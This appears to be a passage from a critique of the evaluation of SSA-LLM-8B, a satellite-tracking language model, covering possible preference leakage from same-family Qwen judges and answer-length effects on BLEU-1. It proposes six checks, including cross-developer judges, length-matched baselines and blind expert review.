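The teacher that wrote the training answers, the model that filtered them and the judge all belong to the Qwen family, so preference leakage could have raised the win rate. The opponent is also a Qwen model, but it had not trained on these answers.

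Qwen3-Max's scores had also influenced the training answers before it judged the comparison. Linghu and colleagues generated questions and answers with 25 combinations of settings for retrieving source passages, and Qwen3-Max scored the results out of 10. They built the dataset with the highest-scoring combination, which got 7.55.

When reasoning was turned on, SSA-LLM-8B's lead on BLEU-1 grew from 31 points to 36, but its win rate fell by almost nine points. The judge evidently responded to something in Qwen3-8B's reasoned answers that BLEU-1 did not capture. The win rate therefore contains some information that BLEU-1 doesn't, though this doesn't show that the information concerns satellites.

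### Checks that would settle the matter

Most of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect, because nobody would have to train the model again.

1. Linghu and colleagues could publish the average answer lengths, along with ROUGE-1 precision and recall. EvalScope prints precision and recall by default, and according to EvalScope's *General-QA* its main score for open questions is the recall version of ROUGE-L, so they may already have these figures. If Qwen3-8B's answers were short, its precision should be about 66% and its recall about 31%. In the invented example with long answers, precision is 31% and recall 68%.

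2. They could give Qwen3-8B the guideline for each type of question and ask for answers as long as the references. If its BLEU-1 rose from 21 to around 50 without any training, the original gain would say very little about knowledge. Repeating the pairwise comparison with these answers would show how much of the win rate survives.

3. A judge from another developer could repeat the comparison with the reference answers in view. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues replaced their GPT-4 judge with Claude 3 Opus, the win rate of one open model, Yi-34B, went from 23% to 47%.

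4. Some of the questions ask for a calculation, such as the value of a parameter, and a program or an engineer could check the result. EvalScope's *Large Language Model* recommends scoring against a reference for questions "with clear correct answers", which fits these much better than questions about the best design for a system. EvalScope can also have a judge model mark each answer as right or wrong against the reference. New questions from engineers who had no part in the data would test whether the knowledge extends beyond the original process.

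5. SSA-LLM-8B could face other opponents, including a larger general model and Qwen3-8B with a search tool. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. If so, a win over one baseline can't safely predict the result against another. Linghu and colleagues say that computing costs limited their comparisons between models, but this applies more to training further models than to testing existing ones.

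6. Specialists in satellite tracking could compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and record factual errors separately from their overall preference. If they preferred SSA-LLM-8B on 82 of 100 questions, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points, which is precise enough to confirm a clear lead. Linghu and colleagues name expert evaluation as future work.
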